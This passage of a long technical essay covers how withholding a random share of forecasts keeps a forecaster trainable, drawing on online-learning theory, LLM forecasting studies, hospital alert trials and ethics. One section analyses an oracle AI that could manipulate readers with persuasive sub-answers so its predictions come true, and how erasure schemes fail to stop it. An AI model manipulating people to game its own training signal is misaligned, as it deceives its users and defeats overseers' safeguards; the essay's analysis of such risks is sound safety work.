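No method can do much better in the worst case. With two experts, every forecaster has an expected regret of at least 0.14 T/√m on some sequences of outcomes. For the hospital's 100,000 forecasts and 1,000 withheld outcomes, this lower limit is about 440, and the upper limit is about 3,700.

Substituting m = pT shows that the regret grows as 1/√p, so at p = 1% it is ten times what it would be if every outcome were seen. Comparing published bounds would give a factor of twenty, because the usual bound for a forecaster that sees every outcome, √(T ln K / 2), is half of what the formula above gives at p = 1. The extra factor of two comes from a loose step in that formula's proof. Hoeffding's inequality, which gives the tighter bound when every outcome is visible, can be applied to the observed rounds alone, and the bound is then T √(ln K / 2m). The average regret per forecast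 depends only on m, however, so reaching the same average at p = 1% takes 100 times as many forecasts.

The theory also counts errors on published cases. For the hospital, these must be measured against what would have happened without a forecast, which nobody observes. Because the withheld cases are drawn at random, they are a fair sample of those outcomes, so the argument still holds.

The worst-case guarantee greatly overstates how many withheld outcomes the hospital needs. It limits average regret to 0.037 per forecast, but using model B (trained on published outcomes) instead of the accurate model A raises average loss by only 0.00033. Lowering the bound to 0.00033 would take about 13 million withheld outcomes, while an ordinary paired test needs 16,000. The guarantee must hold even for the hardest possible sequences, in which events have close to even odds, whereas the hospital's events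 are rare.

*On Adaptivity in Information-constrained Online Learning* (Mitra and Gopalan, 2019) gives regret bounds that improve when errors vary little. The bounds replace one factor of T with Q, the total squared variation of the errors around their averages. Most of the hospital's errors are close to zero, so Q is about 1,300 a year for the better model. That would cut the regret to roughly a ninth, but the theorem doesn't apply because it requires pQ to be at least about 70,000 here, and pQ is 13. A second algorithm, whose bound uses the combined variation of all the models, has no such condition and would cut the regret to about a sixth, ignoring constants.

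In *Online Learning with Sublinear Best-Action Queries*, Russo, Celli and colleagues (2024) beat the standard rate by showing the forecaster the best action before it chooses. The hospital can't do this, because it learns the outcome of a withheld case only afterwards.

### Looking more often when the experts disagree

An outcome teaches little if all the experts predicted it. Castro, Hellström and van Erven (2023), in *Adaptive Selective Sampling for Online Prediction with Experts*, therefore let the chance of looking depend on disagreement. If A is the weighted share of experts who predict the event, their forecaster looks with probability

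4A(1 − A) + η/3, up to a maximum of 1.

The forecaster is certain to look at the outcome when the split is even, and has about a 36% chance of looking when the split is 90–10. With two experts and 100,000 forecasts, that chance never falls below 0.25%. The forecaster's expected regret has the same upper bound as if it had seen every outcome.

The saving depends on the experts. If one of them beats all the others by at least Δ per round on average, the number of outcomes needed is roughly √T/Δ², ignoring constants and logarithms. At the hospital's scale, those constants and logarithms matter. With 100,000 forecasts and two experts, the full formula gives more than 100,000 outcomes unless Δ is above 0.74, so it guarantees no saving in any realistic case. In the worst case, every method needs a number of outcomes proportional to T to keep that regret bound.

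The simulations are more encouraging. Castro and colleagues ran 50,000 rounds with 225 experts, each predicting 1 above its own cut-off on a line and 0 below it. The forecaster had only slightly more regret than one that observed every outcome, and it observed far fewer. In the easier of two settings, its results were consistent with a theory in which halving the average regret takes 1.6 times as many observed outcomes, compared with 2.5 times for a forecaster that observes them all.

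The method doesn't transfer directly to the hospital, because it scores yes-or-no predictions. Even high-risk patients have only a 21% chance of the event, so any sensible expert predicts "no" for every patient. Models A and B would never disagree, and the forecaster would keep its rate of looking at the minimum while B kept understating the risk for 5,000 patients. A version for probabilities would have to measure disagreement about the size of the risk. It would also need the weights, because the chance of looking would differ between patients.

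### Answers built from several steps

An oracle may help with a hard question by answering smaller ones and letting people combine the answers. If only the final answer is withheld, the smaller answers still influence those people. In the worst case, the oracle answers every smaller question with an argument that persuades people to repeat it, and then predicts the final answer perfectly.

To rule this out, all k steps of an answer have to go unread together. If the computer makes a separate draw for each step, they all go unread with probability pᵏ. For three steps at p = 1%, that is one answer in a million, or one every ten years at the hospital's rate. A single draw for the whole answer keeps the probability at p.

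The single draw has its own drawback, because people must then do all the work without help. If every question leads to three more, four levels deep, they have to answer 121 questions. They may not finish, and the oracle would then learn to predict an unfinished answer. It may be better to ask what a team would write after a day working unaided, which takes only one draw and no chain of sub-questions.

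One compromise suggested in online discussions of the oracle design is to increase the erasure probability from each step to the next. Independent rates of 1%, 10% and 50% would give the hospital 50 complete erasures a year, but would also withhold half of its third-step answers. The hospital could limit this loss by raising the later rates only when the first answer has been withheld. If it raised them to 100% in those cases, the first draw would determine whether all three answers were withheld, as in the single-draw design.

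The other suggestion is to increase the reward with the number of unread steps, so that most of the expected reward comes from complete erasures. If each step independently has a 1% chance of going unread, one or two of the three steps go unread in 2.97% of answers, and all three in 0.0001%. The reward for a complete erasure would have to be more than 29,700 times the reward for a partial one. Nobody loses any extra answers, but the hospital still gets only one complete example in ten years, and that example would outweigh everything else in training.

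A more elaborate idea is to subtract the average error on the other withheld answers from each answer's error, so that making people predictable cannot improve every answer's score. Its proposer admitted that this changes nothing under gradient descent. The subtracted term doesn't depend on the answer being trained, so its gradient is zero.

### How many outcomes language models have needed

Several groups have recently trained language models to forecast news events by rewarding them for accuracy once the answer is known. The sizes of their datasets give a rough idea of how many outcomes it takes to train a modern forecaster.

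Turtel and colleagues trained a model with 14 billion parameters on 10,000 yes-or-no questions from the prediction market Polymarket, which lowered its Brier score from 0.215 to 0.199. Adding 100,000 automatically generated questions and taking the median of seven forecasts lowered the score to 0.190. The market scored 0.151. They used each question only once because repeated passes led to severe overfitting, so they could not make up for a small dataset by reusing it.

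Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)* (2026) reports a similar experiment with about 10,000 questions. Training raised the score of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b from 38.6 to 45.8, on a scale where always answering 50% earns 0 and perfect foresight earns 100. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (2025), Chandak, Goel and colleagues generated 52,183 questions from news articles. They avoided yes-or-no questions because bad reasoning gets those right half the time. When their only quality filter was removing leaked answers, they needed three times as much data and computation for the same performance.

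*Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, 2026) uses the smallest of these datasets, 2,113 Polymarket questions, to train a model that searches the web. The trained model scored 0.254 (lower is better), slightly better than the 0.256 of Anthropic's older Claude Opus 4.5, but always answering 50% would have beaten both with 0.25. Training cut the model's calibration error by 31%, so 2,113 outcomes were enough to make it less overconfident or underconfident, but not enough to make it useful on questions this hard.

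If people had been acting on these forecasts, and the developers could have used only a withheld 1%, they would have needed the following:

| Training set | Outcomes | Forecasts needed at p = 1% | Years at the hospital's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Afifi and colleagues | 2,113 | 211,300 | 2.1 |
| Thinking Machines | about 10,000 | 1 million | 10 |
| Turtel and colleagues, market questions | 10,000 | 1 million | 10 |
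| Chandak and colleagues | 52,183 | 5.2 million | 52 |
| Turtel and colleagues, all questions | 110,000 | 11 million | 110 |

The developers didn't have to withhold anything, because the events had already happened and nobody had seen the model's forecasts. Others train on questions that are still open, which is closer to a withholding scheme. *FutureWorld* (2026) describes a system that makes forecasts and receives rewards when the events resolve. The training questions in *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) are also open, but they resolve only after training ends, so the rewards come from a rubric (a set of grading criteria) instead of the outcomes.

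A less noisy target would reduce the number of outcomes needed. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) reports better learning from the prices of heavily traded prediction markets than from final outcomes. A single outcome at even odds has a variance of 0.25, while a price that is typically 10 points off has an error variance of 0.01, so one such price is as informative as about 25 outcomes if its errors are unbiased. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, says that choosing between the two rewards means trading variance for bias. The bias is serious where forecasts change events, because traders bet on what will happen after everyone has reacted. A good price therefore estimates g(x), the risk with a forecast, but the hospital needs f(x).

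### Starting from a trained model

Most of these models' skill came from their earlier training. The model in the Thinking Machines experiment scored 38.6 before it was trained on any of the 10,000 outcomes. Training on them added 7.2 points, but only 3 without Mantic's research and forecasting tools.

The hospital can estimate its own saving from the learning curve, which shows how a model's error falls as its training cases increase. For a standard statistical model with d coefficients, fitted to n cases, the expected loss of accuracy from limited data is about d/(2n) on the logarithmic score. This score is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. On the same scale, knowing which patients are high-risk improves the score by 0.019 per patient over giving everyone a risk of 2%.

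If the hospital fits a model with 20 coefficients from scratch to one year's 1,000 withheld cases, it loses about 0.010, or half the benefit of telling patients apart. The actual loss is probably larger, because the approximation understates it with only 20 events. If the hospital instead starts from a good existing model and uses the withheld cases only to correct the overall level of risk, it fits one parameter (d = 1) and loses 0.0005.

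Records from before the hospital had a forecaster are a natural source for that first model. One year of them contains 2,000 events, as many as 100 years of withholding at 1%. But they reflect the care patients received then, so a single correction is enough only if every group's risk has since changed in roughly the same proportion. If high-risk patients now fare much better and low-risk patients don't, the hospital needs a separate correction for each group, and enough events among withheld cases in each group to estimate it.

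Starting from a trained model is also safer for a powerful oracle. An untrained oracle gives nearly random answers, and people would read, on average, about 99 of them before the first erasure gives it anything to be trained on if p = 1%, or about 100,000 at Christiano's rate of 0.001%. If the chance that a random answer manipulates its reader is comparable to p, the manipulation may well happen before the first erasure. An oracle that can already forecast can use its rare erasures to adjust to changes in the world.

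## What withholding does to the people who get no warning

Every outcome that the forecaster learns from belongs to a patient who went without a warning. For a patient with features x, the expected harm of withholding the forecast is

h(x) = f(x) − g(x),

the risk without a forecast minus the risk with one. In the invented hospital this is 0.1 percentage points for a low-risk patient and 8.1 points for a high-risk one. The hospital would have to withhold about 1,000 low-risk forecasts to cause one extra event, but only about 12 high-risk ones.

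The harm from withholding depends on the forecaster and the staff as well as on the patient. If nurses ignore the forecasts, withholding them does patients no harm. If the forecasts lead staff to give the wrong treatment, h(x) is negative and patients do better without them. The hospital therefore has to measure the harm, which takes a long time using only its own withheld cases. By the earlier formula for comparing two event rates, it needs about 200 withheld cases to detect the harm to high-risk patients, which takes four years at p = 1%. For low-risk patients it needs about 78,000, which takes more than 80 years. Until then it has to rely on trials done elsewhere.

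### Trials that hid alerts from some patients

Wilson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury*, tested a pop-up alert for doctors whose patients' kidneys had suddenly begun to fail, a condition doctors often miss. The alert reported an injury that had already happened, so it was not strictly a forecast, but the trial had the same design as a withholding scheme. In six American hospitals, the records system randomly assigned 6,030 patients to a visible alert or a "silent" one, which the computer logged but nobody saw.

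Within 14 days, 21.3% of the patients with visible alerts had got worse, needed dialysis or died, compared with 20.9% of those with silent alerts. So hiding the alert did no harm on average. But in the two non-teaching hospitals, 15.6% of patients with visible alerts died, compared with 8.6% of those with silent ones. h(x) there was about −7 points, almost as large as the harm to the invented hospital's high-risk patients but in the opposite direction.

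This last result is based on 92 deaths, and Wilson and colleagues grouped the hospitals into teaching and non-teaching only after seeing the data, so chance may have exaggerated it. But the death rate in those two hospitals had also been 8.6% in the two years before the trial, so the patients with visible alerts were the unusual group. Wilson and colleagues looked for a cause, such as too much intravenous fluid or too many other alerts, and found none. They call the finding a hypothesis to test, which seems right, though a hospital planning to show such alerts to everyone should worry about it.

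Other studies of kidney alerts also suggest that hiding them does little harm. In *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested an alert combined with a set of recommended treatments in a trial of 2,208 patients. The combination changed how doctors treated patients but did not improve the patients' outcomes. In *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2024) pooled 13 studies and found no link between alerts and lower mortality, although kidney injury worsened in fewer patients with alerts.

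Some warnings save lives. Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues (2024), in *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System*, studied a model that infers how worried nurses are from how they write up their observations. They randomly chose 37 of 74 hospital units to see the model's scores and hid the scores from the rest, for a year at each of two health systems. Over about 61,000 hospital stays, 0.55% of patients died in the units with scores and 0.95% in those without. NEJM Journal Watch translates this into one death prevented for every 250 patients, so withholding the scores for 1,000 patients would lead to about four more deaths.

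In the same trial, unplanned transfers to intensive care were 25% more likely where staff saw the scores, perhaps because staff acted sooner. A hospital that had chosen these transfers as its "dangerous event" would have concluded that the scores were harmful. Hospitals need to measure h(x) on an outcome that patients care about, and death or lasting injury is less likely to mislead than an event that depends on staff decisions.

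The benefit can also be as uneven as in the invented hospital. *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (2024) describes a trial of 15,965 patients in which a model read heart tracings and warned doctors about patients likely to die. Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients died in the group with warnings and 4.3% in the group without. Most of the reduction was among patients with high-risk tracings, whose death rate was about 31% lower with warnings. Such successes are still rare, and *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a systematic review, found no other randomised trial that reported a reduction in deaths as its main result.

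| Warning | Outcome | Hidden | Shown | Harm of withholding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney injury, all six hospitals | Worsening, dialysis or death in 14 days | 20.9% | 21.3% | −0.4 points |
| Kidney injury, two non-teaching hospitals | Death in 14 days | 8.6% | 15.6% | −7.0 points |
| Nurses' concern | Death in hospital | 0.95% | 0.55% | 0.4 points |
| Heart tracing | Death in 90 days | 4.3% | 3.6% | 0.7 points |

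Two trials reported in 2026 found little or no benefit from showing patients' risk. *A randomized controlled trial of artificial intelligence-based analytics for clinical deterioration* (Keim-Malpass, Ratcliffe and colleagues, 2026) reports that displaying patients' changing risk for some beds and not for others did not improve outcomes. ReachMD's *MARS-ED Trial* (2026) describes a score for emergency departments that identified patients in danger better than the standard scores did, but doctors changed their treatment plan for only 1 of the 644 patients whose score they saw.

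Withholding a score like that one would do almost no harm, but it would also be almost pointless. If a forecast changes nothing, f(x) equals g(x) and the hospital can train on published outcomes. The hospital needs to withhold forecasts only when they affect patients, and if that effect is good, withholding them does harm, so no choice of forecaster avoids the ethical problem.

### The ethical objections

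Chislett, Aslett and colleagues (2024), in *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management*, ask whether a health service may withhold risk scores at all. Much of the difficulty concerns equipoise, the genuine uncertainty among experts about which treatment is better. Equipoise normally justifies assigning patients at random, but it appears to be missing here. Either the warnings have proved useful, and the hospital knowingly gives worse care to the patients whose warnings it withholds, or they have not, and the hospital has no reason to use the forecaster.

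Chislett and colleagues answer that a trial exists to gain knowledge, whereas withholding maintains a tool that would otherwise decay. That explains why a hospital would want to withhold forecasts, but it does not remove the loss to the patient. A better answer is that a hospital whose warnings worked five years ago may not know whether they still do. The kidney trial also suggests that a warning can be harmless in one hospital and dangerous in another. This uncertainty makes withholding easier to defend, but only for the patients it concerns. If everyone expects a warning to help high-risk patients, uncertainty about low-risk patients does not justify withholding it from the high-risk ones.

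Doctors also have a duty to act for the good of the patient in front of them (beneficence), and an accurate score helps them do so. But the same duty to patients as a whole is a reason to keep the score accurate, even if that means withholding it for some of them. The duty to avoid harm (non-maleficence) creates a similar conflict. A patient whose score is withheld may miss a treatment, but a score that understates danger harms the patients whose doctors trust it. Consent doesn't resolve these conflicts, because a patient's agreement doesn't entitle a doctor to expose that patient to serious harm.

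Withholding limits patients' autonomy. They can still choose any treatment they could have had before, but they lose information they could have used in choosing, and they have no say in whether their doctor consults the model. Withholding also strains the duty to tell the truth, because a patient who knew that the hospital could calculate a score would reasonably expect to get one. Chislett and colleagues note that British law does not necessarily require consent to train a model on health records, and that patients need not consent before a doctor uses one. Withholding may still need consent, because it disadvantages the patient for other people's benefit.

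Asking for consent would bias the data, though, and may also be less fair. Volunteers for medical research differ from other patients, so a model trained on them may be less accurate for groups that didn't volunteer. Those who did would bear all the risk. Doctors might press some patients to take part, and members of an under-represented group might feel they had to volunteer so that the model would work for people like them. Choosing at random from all patients avoids these problems, but only because no one is asked for consent.

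Chislett and colleagues also consider withholding scores from randomly chosen whole hospitals or districts. Each doctor could then use everything available locally, and patients in the same place would get the same care. But care would depend on where patients live, and a few districts may not represent the country. The service would also have to withhold many more forecasts to learn as much, because patients in one place tend to have similar outcomes (see the section on sample size).

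Whether withholding is acceptable depends heavily on the setting. Chislett and colleagues think it could be acceptable for Scotland's score for emergency admissions, but conclude that withholding the Epic Sepsis Model's warnings would be a gross violation of research ethics, with or without consent. The Scottish score predicts admissions over the next year, family doctors weigh it alongside much other information, and any harm from withholding it is likely to be small and slow. The Epic model updates its estimate every 15 minutes for hospital patients who may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

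Yet researchers have deliberately hidden sepsis alerts from hospital staff. In a trial at five Saudi hospitals, a simpler alert first ran on 45 wards without staff seeing it, and the researchers then made it visible on five more wards every two months. According to Patient Safety Learning's *Electronic sepsis screening among patients admitted to hospital wards* (2024), significantly fewer patients died within 90 days when staff could see the alert. Hiding it was defensible while nobody knew whether it worked. Now that there is good evidence that it does, another hospital would find it much harder to justify hiding the same alert to retrain it.

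### The cost of refusing to withhold

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues reply that refusing to withhold forecasts also harms people. They argue that a holdout set limits the harm from missing or inaccurate scores to its members, while the alternatives make the scores inaccurate for everybody. They call it an ethical imperative to at least consider using a holdout set.

The invented hospital's numbers partly support them. Withholding 1% of forecasts causes about 5 extra events a year. If the hospital instead retrains on published outcomes, the new forecasts falsely reassure staff about high-risk patients, and about 405 more patients have the event in each year that staff rely on them. Nearly all of these patients are high-risk, so the harm is not really spread across everyone. High-risk patients bear most of the harm under either policy. Withholding leaves about 50 of them a year without a warning,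 while retraining on published outcomes gives about 5,000 a misleading one.

Retraining on published outcomes is a poor alternative, however, and the hospital could also leave the old model alone. If usual care and patients' risks stay the same, the old forecasts remain correct and the hospital gains only reassurance from the five events a year. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues assume that the true risks keep changing, which is realistic over many years but may not be over two or three. Their proof also concerns large amounts of data, and compares withholding with methods that stay slightly wrong however much data they have. With only 20 withheld events a year, a model trained on those events alone could easily be less accurate than a slightly biased model trained on thousands.

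Even if withholding scores prevents more events than it causes, some of the people who go without a score will not benefit from the improved one. Most of the Scots whose score the health service withheld this year would still be using the service when the improved score arrived, so they could benefit from it. But a woman whose pre-eclampsia score is withheld during her last pregnancy would not benefit, because she would have no further use for the score.

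One defence of withholding is that each generation of patients benefits from the forecasts withheld from earlier ones. Before the draw, a high-risk patient has a 99% chance of a warning that earlier withheld cases have kept accurate, and a 1% chance of no warning. The expected loss from the draw is 1% of 8.1 points, or 0.08 points, and many patients would accept that for a forecaster they could trust. This seems fair if the hospital tells patients about it and the withheld cases do keep the forecaster accurate. A lower withholding rate is not always more ethical, because if the hospital withholds too few forecasts to ever correct the model, a few patients lose their warnings without any benefit to later patients.

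The bargain is harder to defend after the draw, when the computer has stored a forecast of 21% for a specific patient. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues avoid this by not calculating scores for the holdout set. That may make staff more comfortable, but it changes little for the patients, since the hospital knows in advance that about 50 of the 1,000 will be at high risk and chooses not to find out which.

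How much the forecaster knows matters more. If everyone is confident that this patient's risk is 21%, the hospital will learn very little from the outcome, and withholding the warning endangers the patient for almost no information. If the forecast may well be wrong, the hospital learns more from the outcome, and the patient loses less by not being warned. Withholding is easiest to justify when the hospital has a specific reason to doubt its forecasts, such as a new treatment or a change in who is admitted. But a confident forecaster may be out of date, and the hospital can discover this only by checking some cases in which the forecaster was confident.

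### Safeguards and their effect on the data

As a basic safeguard, patients whose forecasts are withheld get all the care they would have had if the forecaster did not exist. This doesn't harm the data, since f(x) is by definition the risk under usual care. But staff can't give usual care if the missing forecast misleads them. Suppose the hospital shows an alert for each high-risk patient and nothing for the others. At p = 1%, only about 1 in 1,900 of the patients without an alert is high-risk, so a nurse will reasonably take the lack of an alert as a sign of low risk. The 50 high-risk patients whose alerts are withheld may then get less attention than they would on a ward with no forecaster. If so, estimates of f(x) based on their outcomes will be too high.

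The hospital can avoid falsely reassuring staff by showing "no forecast available" for withheld cases, so that they know which patients to assess for themselves. Staff may also watch those patients unusually closely, which is good for the patients but makes the estimate of f(x) too low. A slightly low estimate is acceptable if it avoids false reassurance, but the hospital should check whether nurses visit these patients more often than they visited similar patients before the hospital introduced the forecaster.

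An emergency override would reveal a withheld forecast if the patient seemed to be in danger. Its effect on the data depends on what triggers it. If a nurse sees a patient getting worse and calls a doctor, that is usual care, and the case remains valid as long as nobody opens the forecast. If the computer reveals every forecast above 20%, it prevents about four of the five avoidable events a year, but the hospital no longer withholds forecasts for any high-risk patients. It would learn from about 9.5 events a year, all in low-risk patients, instead of 20, and could never discover that a forecast of 21% had become wrong.

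An override that relies on staff's judgement leaves a less obvious gap in the data. Suppose doctors ask to see the forecasts for the sicker half of the withheld high-risk patients, whose risk is 30%, and leave the other half, whose risk is 12%. From the remaining cases, the hospital would estimate that high-risk patients have a 12% risk. That is slightly worse than the 12.9% it would have got from published outcomes, so the override would have defeated the purpose of withholding.

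Something similar happened in the trial by Keim-Malpass and colleagues. Clinicians moved 11% of patients into or out of the beds with risk displays, and the sicker patients tended to end up in the beds that had them. The researchers had to remove the moved patients from the analysis, which undermined the randomisation. Staff who believe in a forecaster will understandably find ways to use it for the patients they worry about.

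A hospital that wants an override should therefore base it on a written rule that uses only recorded information, so that the hospital at least knows which kinds of patient are missing. If it wants to keep learning about those patients, it can withhold their forecasts at a lower rate rather than never. When it measures whether warnings work, it should keep overridden patients in the withheld group. This keeps the comparison fair but understates the benefit of warnings. Overridden cases are not useful for training, because staff have seen the forecast.

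Individual consent is hard to obtain without spoiling the experiment. In The BMJ's *The challenge of minimal risk in e-alert trials* (2021), Wilson lists the main conditions under which an ethics board could waive consent for the kidney trial. The alert must not infringe patients' rights or welfare, requiring consent must make the study impractical, and the risk must be no more than minimal. Consent was impractical because researchers could not tell patients about a kidney injury and then ask them not to mention it to their doctors. The board agreed that a purely informational alert carried minimal risk, but Wilson and colleagues later said this assumption had proved incorrect.

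Under the same conditions, the invented hospital might get a waiver for its low-risk patients, who lose 0.1 points, but no board should call a loss of 8.1 points minimal. A workable compromise is to tell all patients that the hospital withholds a small random share of forecasts, and to let anyone opt out before the draw. The draw remains random among those who stay, and nobody learns whose forecast is missing. If the patients who opt out differ only in ways the hospital records, it can correct for their absence with importance weights. If they are frailer in ways it doesn't record, its estimate will be too low, just as with the doctors' override. Telling patients in advance also reduces the risk that they discover the scheme later and lose trust in the hospital.

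Delaying a forecast can be fairer than withholding it entirely. Suppose again that the event is equally likely on each of the 90 days after the forecast, and that warnings start to work as soon as staff see them. The hospital could withhold 1,000 forecasts for the full 90 days, or delay 10,000 of them by 9 days. Either way, it would see about 20 events unaffected by warnings, about 5 of which warnings would have prevented. With the delay, no patient loses more than a tenth of the protection. But the hospital would learn only about the first 9 days, and if early warnings are the most valuable, the delay would do more harm than estimated here. Delay suits Scotland's one-year score much better than a sepsis alert, which can lose its value within minutes.

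Rotating whose forecasts are withheld spreads the burden when people receive many forecasts. If the Scottish service chose 1% of people and withheld their monthly scores for a year, each would lose twelve. If it drew a new 1% every month, about 11% of people would lose at least one score that year, and most of those would lose only one. The total number of withheld scores would be the same, but the data would be much worse, because the outcome is an emergency admission within the next year and doctors would see the person's score again a month later. Rotation works only if the outcome arrives before the next forecast and earlier warnings have no lasting effect.

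The Saudi sepsis trial switched wards from hidden alerts to visible ones, and never back. Every ward eventually got the alert, which makes the delay easier to accept. But most hidden periods came early and most visible ones late, so the analysis had to separate the alert's effect from other changes over nearly two years, including the start of the Covid-19 pandemic. Once every ward has switched, such a design also produces no new withheld cases, so it can test a forecaster but can't keep one up to date.

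Most trials have rules for stopping early. In the kidney trial, an outside safety board reviewed the data four times. Its guidelines were to stop if the halfway analysis showed a benefit with a p-value of 0.001 or less, or harm with a p-value of 0.005 or less. The results met neither threshold. The two non-teaching hospitals had not yet enrolled anyone, and the board's analyses did not separate the results by hospital. The eventual difference in deaths at those two hospitals had a p-value of 0.003, which would have met the threshold for harm if the board had applied it to them separately. Coons reports that for later work, Wilson planned a separate safety analysis for the non-teaching hospitals, with an outside board to decide whether to continue.

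Such rules are weak when withholding is rare. The invented hospital expects 20 events a year among its withheld patients. Suppose its board decides to stop the scheme if there are 30 or more, which would happen by chance in about 2% of years. If withholding does twice the harm the hospital believed, the expected number rises to only 25, and the board would stop the scheme in fewer than one year in five. Stopping after an unusually bad year would also leave the hospital with an exaggerated estimate of f(x). It is safer to set an end date and a maximum number of withheld high-risk forecasts in advance, and to review both whenever a trial elsewhere gives better evidence about the harm.

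The board also has to decide in advance which results would make it stop withholding warnings and which would make it stop publishing forecasts. If patients whose warnings are withheld do clearly worse than expected, the hospital should restore their warnings. If they do clearly better than patients with warnings, as they did in the two non-teaching hospitals, the hospital should stop publishing the forecasts until it knows why.

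## Choosing what share of forecasts to withhold

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues choose the withholding rate that minimizes the sum of the harm to patients who get no warning and the harm that a poorly trained forecaster does to everyone else. If the hypothetical hospital trains a new model from scratch every year, the best rate is 10% of its forecasts, ten times the starting rate. For a service a hundred times as large, the best rate is 1%.

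### Adding up the two costs

Suppose the hospital makes N forecasts between one update of its model and the next. It withholds n of them, trains a new model on those cases, and uses that model until the following update. The expected cost per period is

ℓ(n) = k₁n + k₂(n)(N − n).

Here k₁ is the expected number of dangerous events in a case without a forecast, and k₂(n) is the expected number in a case with a published forecast, when the model has learned from n withheld cases. Both could instead measure anything else the hospital wants to keep low. As n grows, the first term rises steadily, while k₂(n) falls because the model improves. k₂ is therefore a learning curve, measured in events instead of prediction errors.

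The total has a single lowest point if four conditions hold: the cost of a withheld case doesn't depend on how many others the hospital withholds, more training data always helps, each extra case helps less than the one before, and a model with enough data does better than no model. The best n is then always above the break-even number, which is the number of training cases at which a model does as well as no forecasts.

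For many simple models, the squared error due to limited data falls as 1/n. If the extra events are proportional to the squared error, then k₂(n) = A/n for some constant A, counting only events beyond those that would happen with perfect forecasts. The slope of the total cost is k₁ − AN/n², which is zero when

n = √(AN/k₁).

The best n therefore grows as √N, and the best withholding rate, n/N, falls as 1/√N. A hospital with four times as many patients should withhold twice as many forecasts, which is half as large a share of its total. Each withheld forecast helps improve the forecasts for all other patients, so its benefit grows with the number of patients, while the harm to the patient who goes without it stays the same.

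The break-even number is A/k₁, so the best n is also the square root of the product of the break-even number and N. Anyone who can guess how many cases a model needs to be useful can therefore quickly estimate the best n.

Other learning curves give other powers of N. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues recommend the form k₂(n) = An^(−b) + c, where c is the cost that remains with unlimited data. When n is small compared with N, the best n is approximately

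( bAN / (k₁ − c) )^(1/(1+b)),

and the best rate falls as N^(−b/(1+b)). With b = 1 this is the square-root rule. With b = 1/2, which would apply if harm were proportional to the size of the error instead of its square, n grows as N^(2/3) and the rate falls only as N^(−1/3).

At the best n, the harm to patients whose forecasts are withheld is about b times the harm that limited data does to everyone else. When b = 1, the two harms are equal, so a hospital should withhold more forecasts if it finds that withholding does much less harm than the model errors caused by limited data.

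### The best rate for the hospital

Perfect forecasts would prevent 500 events a year among the hospital's 100,000 patients, so the harm of withholding is k₁ = 0.005 events per case. Suppose a model trained on n cases causes 5/n extra events per published case, an invented figure that makes the break-even number 1,000. The earlier estimate, that a 20-coefficient model would keep half its benefit after 1,000 cases, was more favourable, but probably too favourable with only 20 events to learn from.

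The best n is √(1000N), which is 10,000 for the hospital's 100,000 forecasts.

| Withholding rate | Extra events among withheld patients | Extra events from an inaccurate model | Total a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5 | 495 | 500 |
| 2.5% | 13 | 195 | 208 |
| 5% | 25 | 95 | 120 |
| 10% | 50 | 45 | 95 |
| 20% | 100 | 20 | 120 |
| 40% | 200 | 8 | 208 |
| 100% | 500 | 0 | 500 |

If the hospital withholds 1% of its forecasts, it has exactly as many events as it would with no forecaster. It has spared its patients the harm of withholding, but the resulting model is useless. A national service that makes ten million forecasts a year would do best to withhold 100,000 of them, or 1%.

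These figures depend heavily on the assumption that the hospital fits each new model to the newly withheld cases alone. If it trained on the last five years of withheld cases, and the risks had not changed, the best rate would fall to 4.5% and the total to 44 events a year. If it kept a good existing model and corrected only the overall level of risk, it would estimate one number instead of 20, and the extra events might fall to 0.25/n per case. The best rate would then be 2.2%, with a total of 22 events a year, and the starting rate of 1% would bring the total to only 30. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues leave these reductions out of their formula. They point out that old data help only up to a point, because the purpose of an update is to learn what has changed since the old data were collected.

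Withholding a larger share of forecasts would also let the hospital answer other questions sooner. At 10%, it would take about eight months to collect enough withheld cases to detect that the hospital's warnings prevent events, compared with more than six years at 1%.

### How often to update when risks drift

Drift is the reason to keep withholding some forecasts once the hospital has a good model. It also means the hospital has to choose how often to retrain the model.

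Suppose the hospital retrains u times a year and withholds n forecasts before each update. Each year it then pays three costs:

- harm to withheld patients, proportional to nu
- errors from limited data, proportional to N/n
- errors from drift, which are smaller when the model is newer, and proportional to N/u.

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues' main result on withholding under drift is that all three losses grow as N^(2/3) when n and u both grow as N^(1/3), and that no other choice of n and u makes the largest loss grow more slowly. The share of forecasts withheld then falls as N^(−1/3), more slowly than under the square-root rule, because a larger service should also retrain more often.

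Suppose, for example, that each year of a model's age adds 0.001 events per published forecast. With yearly updates, the model in use is six months old on average. If 10% of forecasts are withheld, drift then adds 45 events a year to the 95 in the table, for a total of 140. Yearly updating is about right for the hospital. A service with ten million forecasts should update between four and five times a year and withhold about 46,000 forecasts before each update, or 2.2% of the total.

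The N^(2/3) rate holds only if the service retrains more often as it grows. With a fixed interval between updates, drift harms every published case by the same amount however much training data there is, so the cost is proportional to N, and the best n grows as √N again. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues compare this policy with an imaginary service that learns from unaffected outcomes without withholding anything, and prove that the ratio of the two costs tends to 1 as N grows. The ratio can fall slowly. With yearly updates and the drift assumed above, the hospital's cost is about 2.5 times that of the imaginary service, and it is still 1.2 times at ten million forecasts.

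The exponent also depends on how the risks change. The theorem assumes that they change at a limited speed, so the error from drift grows at most in proportion to the model's age, and the squared error at most in proportion to the age squared. The proof uses a looser bound, in which the squared error grows in proportion to age. With the tighter bound, u should grow as N^(1/5) and n as N^(2/5), and the cost grows only as N^(3/5). The published N^(2/3) is the right rate for risks that wander at random, since their squared distance from the starting point grows in proportion to time.

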